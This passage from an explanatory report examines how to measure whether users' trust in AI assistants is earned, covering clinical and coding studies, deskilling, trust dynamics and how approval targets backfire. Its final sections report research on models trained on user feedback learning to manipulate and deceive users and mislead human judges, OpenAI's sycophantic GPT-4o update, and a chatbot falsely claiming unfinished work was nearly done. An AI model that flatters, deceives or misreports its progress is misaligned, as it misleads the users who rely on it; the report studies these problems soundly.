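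The trial also gives some evidence of errors the tool could add. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A bad warning adds an error only if it makes a patient's care worse. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about 20% of the 1,000 cases and ignored it in 23%. Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool, but a trial of this size could miss rare harms.

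Individual stories can't replace these counts, because clinicians are much less likely to notice, and so to describe, an error the tool led them into than one it helped them avoid. Michigan Public (2026), for example, reports that a Penda clinician credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. The tool may well have prevented a serious error in that case.

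### When patients ask the chatbot themselves

An assistant's accuracy when tested alone can be a very poor guide to how well people do with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used their usual sources.

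Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right condition from the ones a chatbot suggested. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) cites the study as evidence that tests of clinical knowledge can't account for failures in real conversations. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care.

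The comparison shows only that chatbots gave people no advantage over their usual methods, though that advice may still be sensible as a precaution. The models date from 2024, and participants worked from written scenarios. People who are actually ill can describe how they feel and may ask more questions, but they may also be too worried to think clearly.

### Twice as much code

Programmers usually submit their changes as "pull requests", which colleagues can review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. In April 2026, active developers submitted 2.09 times as many per month as in early 2025.

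AI didn't necessarily cause all of that growth. The researchers also compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This gave a main estimate of 1.46 times. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

The usual signs of quality barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that undid an earlier change ("reverts") fell slightly. But people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference.

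A flat revert rate is as ambiguous as a flat correction rate, because developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the rate artificially, because this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer. If developers undo 3 of every 100 changes, always three months later, and the monthly number of changes grows by half in that time, the rate will appear to be 3 / 150 = 2% instead of 3%. Counting each revert against the month of the original change avoids this distortion, as long as every month's changes get the same amount of time for faults to appear.

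The choice of denominator also matters. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Customers were therefore exposed to more failures, even though a smaller share of the work failed. Pull requests that fix bugs rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, though He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They found no sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

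Merge rates are even weaker evidence where review is rare. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects had no outside review or comment. To measure downstream errors in software, a company would do better to trace serious faults in the running product back to the changes that caused them, and compare teams with different levels of access to the assistant.

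### Feeling faster and being faster

People can be wrong even about whether an assistant helps them. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

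The tools have improved since then, but the improvement has become harder to measure. METR (2026) described a new experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on other tasks while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

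Any company could find that, once people depend on an assistant, those who benefit most are the least willing to join a comparison group. Delaying the assistant by a few months for some teams is much easier than taking it away from people who already have it.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but depend on users' impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an unnecessary dashboard. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

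Logs don't solve the problem either, because they don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate that time for 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff. The implied time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a soft upper limit on the true benefit.

Users' impressions are sometimes right. All the clinicians who answered Penda's survey about AI Consult said it improved their care, and the graders also found fewer errors. But three quarters of those clinicians called the improvement "substantial", and neither Penda study detected better patient outcomes.

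### Invented citations in court

In law, the most visible evidence is a count of failures. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases, which listed hundreds by the end of 2025.

The database shows that these errors get past lawyers, but it can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If the number of cases doubles in a year while AI-assisted filings triple, the rate has fallen by a third. The count also rises when judges and opposing lawyers check citations more carefully. The count leaves out the errors that AI prevents, such as when an assistant finds a relevant decision that the lawyer had missed. A real case that the brief misdescribes is also harder to catch than an invented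 one, which anyone can look up, and it could do more damage.

To estimate a rate, researchers could draw a random sample of filings and check every citation. If 20 of 2,000 filings contained an invented case, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a margin of error from about 0.6% to 1.5%. The same check on filings from before 2022 would show how often lawyers cited nonexistent cases before chatbots were common. To learn whether an assistant reduces errors overall, researchers would still need to compare similar lawyers with and without it.

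### What users can do without the assistant

A second outcome to measure is how well users work without the assistant, because they may gradually lose that ability even if the assistant improves their current work. They need to work alone when the service is down or a new kind of case arrives, and they need their own knowledge to catch the assistant's mistakes.

de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. Some researchers have followed people for longer, but they mostly looked at trust and reliance rather than whether people could still reason independently. Someone can rely on an assistant appropriately throughout and still get worse at working without it.

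Before introducing the assistant, the insurer could ask all its handlers to settle 50 old claims without help. Half the teams would then use the assistant for six months, after which all the handlers would settle another 50 old claims, again without help. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 66% among those who had the assistant and rises from 70% to 72% among the rest. The estimated effect is (66 − 70) − (72 − 70) = −6 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the insurer would have reported a loss of 4 points, because it would have missed the improvement that comes with ordinary experience. The two sets of claims should be equally difficult, or half the handlers should get them in the opposite order.

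Handlers who are used to having help may score lower without it because they try less hard, not because they have lost a skill. To test this, the insurer could offer a bonus for right answers on a random half of the test claims. If the gap between the groups disappears on those claims, effort is the more likely explanation.

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4%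 of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The confidence interval for this 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so something else could have caused the change. Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, which may have left doctors more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even when they used AI, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with conditions having changed for everyone. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have been looking less carefully instead. The result justifies a better-controlled study, but it is weak evidence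 that AI had already made these doctors less capable.

Assistants might also teach their users. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that avoid triggering warnings. Switching the tool off for a few weeks and having physicians grade those visits would help show which explanation is right.

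### Advice that nobody can grade

If someone asks an assistant whether to leave their job or end a relationship, no expert can say afterwards what the right decision was. But some of the questions involved may have right answers, such as how much notice the person must give or whether they would lose a pension. Researchers can grade the assistant's answers to these questions and count serious harms, such as a debt the person can't repay.

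They can also ask people before the conversation what they hope to achieve, and months later how far they have got. They still need a comparison group, like the one in the AI Security Institute's trial, because many people's problems improve with time.

Researchers can also ask about regret after a fixed delay, with a question such as "Would you make the same decision again?" If 15% of people with access to the assistant regret their decision after six months, compared with 10% of a randomly chosen group without it, the assistant is probably leading some people to choices they later reject. Detecting that difference would take about 680 people per group. Researchers should ask everyone, including those who ignored the advice, since people can also regret doing nothing.

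Regret reports can't show whether the advice was good. Someone might regret taking a job that was a reasonable choice at the time because the company unexpectedly went bankrupt. Others defend a bad choice because they can't reverse it. People also can't see how the alternative would have turned out. A sycophantic assistant could even reduce regret by continuing to reassure people that they chose well.

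The people who fared worst may also be the least likely to reply. Users who do reply give only their own view of the result. If someone moves abroad on the assistant's advice and is happy there, the partner who gave up a job to follow may feel differently. For decisions that affect a household, it makes sense to ask more than one member.

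## Tracking change over months

Users' trust is earned if it depends on how well the assistant performs, and one measurement can't show that. If claims handlers rate their trust in the insurer's assistant 5 out of 7 in March, that trust may come from months of good recommendations, or they may have trusted it just as much before they ever used it. The insurer needs at least two measurements and a record of who answered each time.

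### How an average rises when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant. 400 rate their trust at 3 out of 7 and 600 rate it at 5, so the mean is 4.2. Over the next three months, the 400 sceptics leave. The mean rises to 5.0, although nobody has changed their rating. A developer who compared the two means would report a gain of 0.8 points, even though 40% of the users had left. If 600 newcomers who rate their trust at 4 then join, the mean drops to 4.5, again without anyone changing their rating.

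Following the same people over time solves only part of the problem, because people may leave when their trust falls. Suppose all 1,000 users had started at 4, and half of them rose to 5 while the other half fell to 3 and left. The average among those who stayed would rise by one point, but the average change across all 1,000 would be zero. The developer should therefore ask people who leave to answer one last time. If few of them reply, it can at least calculate how far trust must have fallen among those who left to cancel the rise among those who stayed.

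### Other reasons for change

Even if nobody leaves, ratings can change for reasons that have little to do with whether the assistant deserves more trust.

The supplier can release an update without announcing it, so the insurer should log the version and run the same test claims through the model every week.

Users may also give the assistant harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose it is right on 90% of simple claims and 60% of difficult ones. If difficult claims grow from 20% to 50% of the total, its overall accuracy falls from 84% to 75% with no change in the model. Trust ratings may then fall because users' earlier trust led them to try it on difficult claims. Reporting accuracy and trust separately for each type of claim avoids this confusion.

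People also get better at writing prompts, and the same model then gives them better answers. Higher trust is then justified, even though the developer hasn't improved anything. To measure the effect, the insurer could take requests that handlers wrote about similar claims in their first and sixth months, run them all through one version of the model, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which month each request came from.

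Novelty can push ratings up for a few weeks and then wear off. Comparing new and experienced users in the same month helps, because both groups use the same version. The comparison is imperfect because early adopters may have been keener from the start.

Experience with one assistant can also affect opinions of another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already used an AI companion to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. About three quarters stayed until the end. From the third week, their perceptions of the generic chatbot started to converge on their perceptions of their own companion. The study was about companionship, so the effect may be weaker for an assistant that processes claims. Still, a handler could rate the insurer's assistant more highly because she has had good results with another at home.

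### What each design can prove

A panel study asks the same people the same questions several times. The other three designs in the table also compare randomly assigned groups, which rules out many more explanations.

| Design | What it can show | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of the same users | Whether individuals' trust or reliance changed | Dropout, model updates, harder tasks, novelty, better prompting |
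| Randomised trial over several weeks | Whether an assistant or feature caused the change | Unequal dropout, paid volunteers, too short a period |
| Staggered rollout, with teams starting in random order | Whether a new version caused the change while other teams were waiting | Contact between teams, and no comparison once everyone has it |
| Random group that stays on the old version | Whether an update caused the change, over a longer period | Resentment at missing out, and an old version that becomes outdated |

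Suppose a random half of the insurer's teams get a new version in April and the rest get it in July. By the end of June, trust has risen by 0.5 points among the teams with the new version and by 0.4 points among those still waiting. The new version accounts for only about 0.1 points of the increase. Something that affected all the teams caused the other 0.4, and researchers running a panel study without waiting teams would have attributed that to the update too.

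From July, the insurer has nothing to compare the new version with unless some users stay on the old one. A few per cent may be enough in a product with many users. This design compares two versions, so it can't show whether having an assistant is better than having none. It would be wrong to leave people on the old version if the update fixes a dangerous fault.

Randomised trials of chatbots have mostly been short. The examples in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) last three to twelve weeks, including a three-week study of sycophantic chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out, that people who agree to take part may be unusual, and that they may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. They also discuss field studies, which capture more natural use but give researchers less control, and simulations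 of long-term use. Simulated users don't drop out, but researchers would have to check their behaviour against real people before drawing conclusions about trust.

Questions about trust can also be timed by how much each person has used the assistant. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers using an AI tool that recommended work schedules. The drivers answered five trust questions when they saw their first schedule and further questions after each day of use. They had 14 days to complete seven days of use, so a driver who worked every other day had as much experience with the tool at each set of questions as one who worked every day. A company can similarly ask users after their tenth, fiftieth and two-hundredth task instead of on fixed dates.

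### Does reliance follow accuracy?

The most direct test of earned trust is to wait until the assistant's accuracy changes on one kind of task, then measure how much users rely on it. If users have learned from the assistant's performance, their reliance should change in the same direction on that kind of task, but not on other tasks.

Suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy on water damage claims from 70% to 85% but leaves it at 95% on windscreen claims. Two months later, the insurer could find either of these patterns in how often handlers switch to the assistant's answer when they first disagreed with it:

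| | Change in accuracy | Reliance follows accuracy | Reliance rises everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage | +15 points | 60% to 72% | 60% to 68% |
| Windscreens | 0 points | 85% to 86% | 85% to 93% |
| Difference between the two changes | | 11 points | 0 points |

In the last column, handlers follow the assistant more on water damage claims, as they should, but the increase is just as large on claims where the assistant didn't improve. They may be responding to the announcement of the update, or they may have got used to agreeing.

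Handlers may switch more often after the update because individual answers are better, which is useful, without changing their opinion of the assistant. Handlers using the plain version switched to 75% of its right corrections and 50% of its wrong ones. If the share of disputed recommendations that are right rises from 50% to 80%, those handlers will switch in 70% of disputes instead of 62.5%, even if they judge each case as before. To measure their opinion of the assistant, the insurer can take a fixed set of old claims with fixed recommendations and show each handler a random half before the update and the other half afterwards. If handlers follow these recommendations more often after the update, and only on water damage claims, they have learned where the assistant improved.

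A fall in accuracy is a tougher test of whether reliance follows accuracy than a rise is. Reliance can increase over time for many reasons, so an increase after an improvement may be a coincidence. When accuracy falls, habit and convenience would keep reliance high. An update that helps with most tasks can make the assistant worse at a few, and those are the tasks to examine.

Researchers can control an AI's accuracy in the laboratory. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's accuracy and explanations affect trust and reliance over a series of legal cases. Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), adds a delivery-planning experiment in which the AI's performance changed over four sessions in two weeks. Kahr concludes that performance was a key factor but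 that people didn't always adapt well when it changed. Some initial experiences anchored their behaviour, so they temporarily relied on the AI too much or too little. Trust and reliance also changed differently over time. The insurer should therefore test both, and do so again some weeks later, because handlers who haven't yet reacted to an update may still do so.

### A simple model of success and failure

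A little probability theory shows how far trust ought to move after each success or failure. In this model, a user's belief about an assistant's reliability is a Beta distribution, which has two numbers, *a* and *b*. They work like counts of the successes and failures the user has seen so far, and the reliability the user expects is

expected reliability = a / (a + b)

A new user with no strong opinion might start at Beta(2, 2), which gives an expected success rate of 2 / 4 = 50%. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*. After 8 successes and 2 failures, the user is at Beta(10, 4) and expects the assistant to be right 10 / 14 = 71% of the time. This is lower than the 80% they have observed because the starting values still pull the estimate toward 50%.

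People may react more strongly to failures than to successes. If each failure counts three times as much as a success, the same ten answers lead to Beta(10, 8), and the expected reliability is 10 / 18 = 56%. More experience won't correct this underestimate. If an assistant is consistently right 80% of the time, the user's estimate will settle at 0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 57%.

Some evidence suggests that people react more strongly to AI errors. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from an AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model. That comparison doesn't measure how much a failure counts relative to a success, so the factor of three is only an illustration.

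Users also can't learn from failures they don't notice. If a user catches only one of the two mistakes and counts the other as a success, they reach Beta(11, 3) and expect 79% accuracy. In the long run, a user who catches half the errors of an assistant that is 80% accurate will believe it is 90% accurate. The two distortions can cancel out. If the same user gives triple weight to the errors they do catch, their estimate settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 75%, which is close to the true 80% by luck.

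A long record makes trust slow to change. Suppose a user has seen 90 right answers out of 100 and has a Beta(92, 12) estimate of the assistant's accuracy, with a mean of 88%. An update then lowers the accuracy to 60%. After another 100 answers, the user's estimate is Beta(152, 52), and they still expect 75% because they have assumed that the assistant hasn't changed. If the developer had announced the update and the user had halved the weight of everything seen before it, they would expect 70%.

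Frequent updates can make it harder for users to trust an assistant, even if every update is an improvement. A user who has to discount old evidence every few weeks never builds up a long enough record to be confident about how the assistant behaves.

### Early errors, recovery and repair

In the simple model, the order of successes and failures makes no difference. Eight successes and two failures lead to Beta(10, 4) whichever come first. Order does seem to matter to real users. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a project summary, reports that people are more likely to lose trust after early errors, even if the AI is accurate afterwards, and generally forgive later ones. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

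Dropout could produce such a difference outside the laboratory. A user who sees the two failures first then expects the assistant to be right 33% of the time, or Beta(2, 4), while one who sees the eight successes first expects 83%, or Beta(10, 2). If people give up on an assistant once they expect it to be right less than 40% of the time, the first user leaves before seeing any successes. The second user's estimate falls only to 71% after the two failures, so that user stays. A survey of current users would include only the second user, and its results might suggest that errors do little harm to trust.

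*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) examined how the timing of errors affects people's willingness to follow AI advice. Kahr's dissertation, which draws on these and other experiments, concludes that people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with an AI system. Trust can therefore recover, though the dissertation adds that this may not always be appropriate. In an experiment in Zhang's thesis on AI decision support, people were especially prone to over-rely on AI recommendations after repeated interactions and in difficult decisions. Common explanations that highlighted the features behind a recommendation didn't solve the problem. A user who tolerates errors may have learned that they are rare or may have stopped looking for them, and planting errors can help show which.

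Pareek et al. (2024) note that improving an assistant's accuracy after it has lost users' trust often fails to bring trust back to its earlier level, and can help only if users can notice the improvement. Someone who asks for legal advice because they don't know the law may be unable to tell that the advice has got better. In that case, the developer could publish independent test results for the kind of question the assistant got wrong.

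Kox, in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, distinguishes three things that can damage trust: errors of ability, unexplained, unexpected behaviour, and a conflict of priorities between the person and the AI. Test results address only the errors. They would not reassure users who discovered that an assistant had put sponsored phone plans at the top of its list, because those users doubt its priorities rather than its competence.

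If an apology brings users' trust ratings back to 5 out of 7 but the assistant keeps making the same mistake, users are worse protected than they were before the apology. The developer should check that the mistake has been fixed before counting recovered trust as a success.

### Five days, six months and several years

The few studies that have followed users over time differ greatly in length and method. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a pre-registered trial from Google DeepMind, is the most tightly controlled. Participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They were randomly assigned to a chatbot that had memory of their earlier conversations, a summary of a survey they had filled in, or no information about them. The researchers analysed the 992 people who completed all five days and passed at least one attention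 check.

Perceived competence rose by about 0.14 points a day and closeness by about 0.15 points, at similar rates in all three groups. A developer who had given everyone a chatbot with memory would probably have credited the memory for the increase. Participants also became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.08 points a day, but their ratings of how appropriate its responses were didn't change.

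Dropout can't explain the rise in closeness. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 108 left before the end. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five days. To cancel that rise, the ratings of those 108 people would have had to fall by more than 5 points each, which is more than the average rating of about 4.2. People may instead have given higher ratings simply because they had grown used to the daily questionnaire. This is harder to rule out because no group filled it in without talking to a chatbot.

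The trial also measured over-reliance by giving participants the chance to accept impossible AI suggestions for using a household item. The groups didn't differ, but Akbulut and colleagues ran this task only once, on the last day, so it can't show whether over-reliance grew along with perceived competence. They also didn't assess whether the advice was good. The trial is strong evidence that repeated use can raise trust without any improvement in the assistant, but it doesn't show whether the higher ratings were deserved.

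Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews at home or at work, and 12 took part in a follow-up. Many described a surge of enthusiasm at first because the chatbot made them feel more capable. Later failures did little to reduce their use. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student who had received a made-up investment figure from a chatbot told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

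Beacock and colleagues conclude that traditional theories of trust can't explain this behaviour, because people were weighing what they gained against the consequences of an error. But those theories already include this kind of weighing, and they also allow for reliance without trust. The study also recruited only people who used a chatbot every day, so it missed anyone who had given up after an early failure. That would make use look resistant to errors even if many people had quit. People can also keep using a chatbot while checking its answers more carefully, which interviews about use may not reveal.

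Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Students | 43% | 61% | 61% |
| Daily AI use | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Perceived reliability (out of 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety (out of 8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

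The researchers interpret these figures as increasingly calibrated trust. The figures don't support that conclusion, because people left and joined between waves, and the survey didn't track whether the AI had become more reliable. The 0.8-point rise in perceived reliability from the first wave to the third also has a margin of error of about 0.8 points if the waves are treated as separate samples. The opposite movement in data safety is more interesting. If it is real, people were distinguishing what AI is good at from what it is safe for, and one overall trust score would have hidden both changes.

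On the survey's most complex problem, 47.8% of answers were correct, and participants' confidence in the solution exceeded their accuracy by about 35 points. A group can therefore use AI almost every day and still badly misjudge it on hard tasks.

The longest experience with an AI system comes from a case study, *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), in which Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts pointed out the system's flaws but had still come to trust it. Inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted their growing trust by making it harder to understand and control.

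The experts sometimes overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. In a log, these overrides would count as rejections of correct advice and lower the system's RAIR. But a planner who rejects an efficient route because it would exhaust the driver may be making the better decision, and the standard for "correct" may have been too narrow. Before treating a falling RAIR as a loss of trust, a company should ask some users why they rejected the advice.

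### Where the studies disagree

Findings differ on how trust develops. Akbulut and colleagues found a steady rise from day to day, while perceived reliability in Hümmer and colleagues' surveys rose once and then levelled off. Beacock and colleagues describe an early surge, and the logistics experts describe slow growth over years. The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Perceived competence, daily use and a person's memory of their early enthusiasm needn't follow the same curve.

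The Indiana summary reports that early mistakes damage trust, but the daily users in the ethnography kept using the assistant despite serious failures. Both findings can be true if early failures drive some people away and interviewers meet only those who stayed. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people before they first use an assistant and keep contacting those who quit.

They also differ on updates. The logistics experts found repeated improvements disruptive, although a developer would expect a better model to raise trust. The insurer could test this by giving some teams each update as it appears and others the same updates bundled twice a year.

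None of these field studies recorded a change in the assistant's accuracy on one kind of task and then checked whether users' reliance on it for those tasks changed accordingly. They show that trust and use can grow, but not that the assistant earned them.

### Reading two quarters together

Suppose the insurer has measured everything in two successive quarters, with the same handlers answering the trust questions each time. In the first quarter, the figures are those of the plain version of the assistant. The last two columns show two possible results for the second quarter:

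| | First quarter | Second quarter, influence earned | Second quarter, influence not earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy of the assistant | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| RAIR | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| RSR | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Planted errors caught | 30% | 34% | 12% |
| Downstream error (wrong final decisions) | 19.0% | 11.9% | 19.6% |
| Error rate of handlers without the assistant | 30% | 30% | 30% |

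Trust rises by the same amount in both cases, so a chart of it on a manager's dashboard would look the same. RAIR also rises in both. The cases differ in RSR and in how many planted errors handlers catch. As with the confident version, handlers in the last column accept more of the assistant's useful corrections, but they also give up more of their own right answers, and that loss outweighs the gain. They also catch far fewer planted errors. The assistant is still worth having, since handlers make more errors without it, but its extra influence in the second quarter hasn't reduced the overall error rate.

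RSR can fall because the assistant has improved. It may stop making obvious mistakes and leave only subtle ones, which even careful handlers will miss more often. The insurer can check for this with planted errors, keeping their difficulty the same over time. If RSR falls while handlers catch as many planted errors as before, the remaining mistakes have probably become harder to spot.

The insurer also needs enough handlers to interpret that row. About 80 per quarter would be enough to detect a fall from 30% to 12%, but detecting a rise from 30% to 34% would take more than 2,000, so the insurer should treat 34% as no change. Handlers who took part in the first round may be more watchful in the second, which makes a fall more convincing and a rise less so. It is better to use different handlers each time.

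Finally, the insurer should split the table by type of claim. If the 6-point gain in accuracy came entirely from water damage claims, handlers should have become more willing to follow the assistant only on those claims.

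## What goes wrong when trust scores become a target

Average trust rose by half a point in both of the insurer's possible second quarters, whether or not the assistant had earned it. Suppose the insurer tells its product team to raise the score from 5.3 to 5.8 by the end of the year. The team could make the assistant more accurate, which might take months. It could also lengthen the explanations, make the tone warmer, drop the warnings about uncertainty, or show the survey only after a claim has gone smoothly. Any of these changes might raise the score, but only better accuracy would give handlers a good reason to trust the assistant more.

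A trust score is a measurable proxy for the quantity that matters. It rises with quality, but also with things that users mistake for quality. People trying to raise the score will tend to use whichever of these is easier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Developers can make user approval a target by training a model on it, using it to choose which version to launch, or setting it as a goal for staff. Training on approval strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, which may include flattery, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter users.

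### When approval picks the worse version

Suppose users press thumbs up or thumbs down after every answer. In 40% of cases they can judge whether the answer is correct, and they approve it only if it is. In the other 60% they can't tell, so they approve answers that match what they already thought. If accuracy and agreement are the same in both kinds of case, then

approval = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.6 × agreement

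| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 75% |
| Answers that match the user's view | 50% | 70% |
| Approval from cases users can judge | 32 points | 30 points |
| Approval from the other cases | 30 points | 42 points |
| Total approval | 62% | 72% |

A team that launches the version with more approval will choose B, which gives five more wrong answers per hundred. Even an assistant that was always right but matched users' views only half the time would lose to B, because its approval would be 40 + 30 = 70%.

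The team can gain 6 points of approval by raising either accuracy by 15 points or agreement with users by 10. Agreement is often also easier to produce, because many users reveal their opinion in the question, while the assistant has to work out the right answer.

Version A would win only if users could judge more than 80% of the answers. That may be realistic for spreadsheet formulas, which people can test on a few numbers, but not for medical or relationship advice.

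### From simulated users to ChatGPT

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with almost everyone else.

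In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave real people only a few minutes to judge each answer. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a text and by 18.3% for programming problems. The models in both experiments are now old, but newer models trained on human feedback have the same incentive to convince judges.

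OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that the company released on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to its use of ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, had helped keep sycophancy in check.

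Approval also influenced the decision to launch. The article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's automated evaluations missed the problem and that testers weren't explicitly told to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But the update did well in A/B tests, which compare the results of giving two versions to different groups of users, and OpenAI launched it.

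OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Still, OpenAI saw no sign of the problem in users' approval, and it withdrew the behaviour within days.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users control more of ChatGPT's behaviour, and it promised to make personal advice a bigger part of its safety work. Later experiments give reason to doubt that long-term satisfaction and user control will be enough.

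### Trusting a chatbot that takes your side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

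In the most realistic of three experiments in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o, chosen at random, for eight rounds. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

| | Effect of the agreeing version |
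|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right (1 to 7) | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1 to 7) | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers (1 to 7) | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence (0 to 7) | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals (0 to 7) | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again (1 to 7) | +0.61 |

Separate scores for competence and honesty wouldn't have exposed the problem, because both rose by about the same amount. Participants also mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever version they had used, and some called the agreeing version "fair" or "honest".

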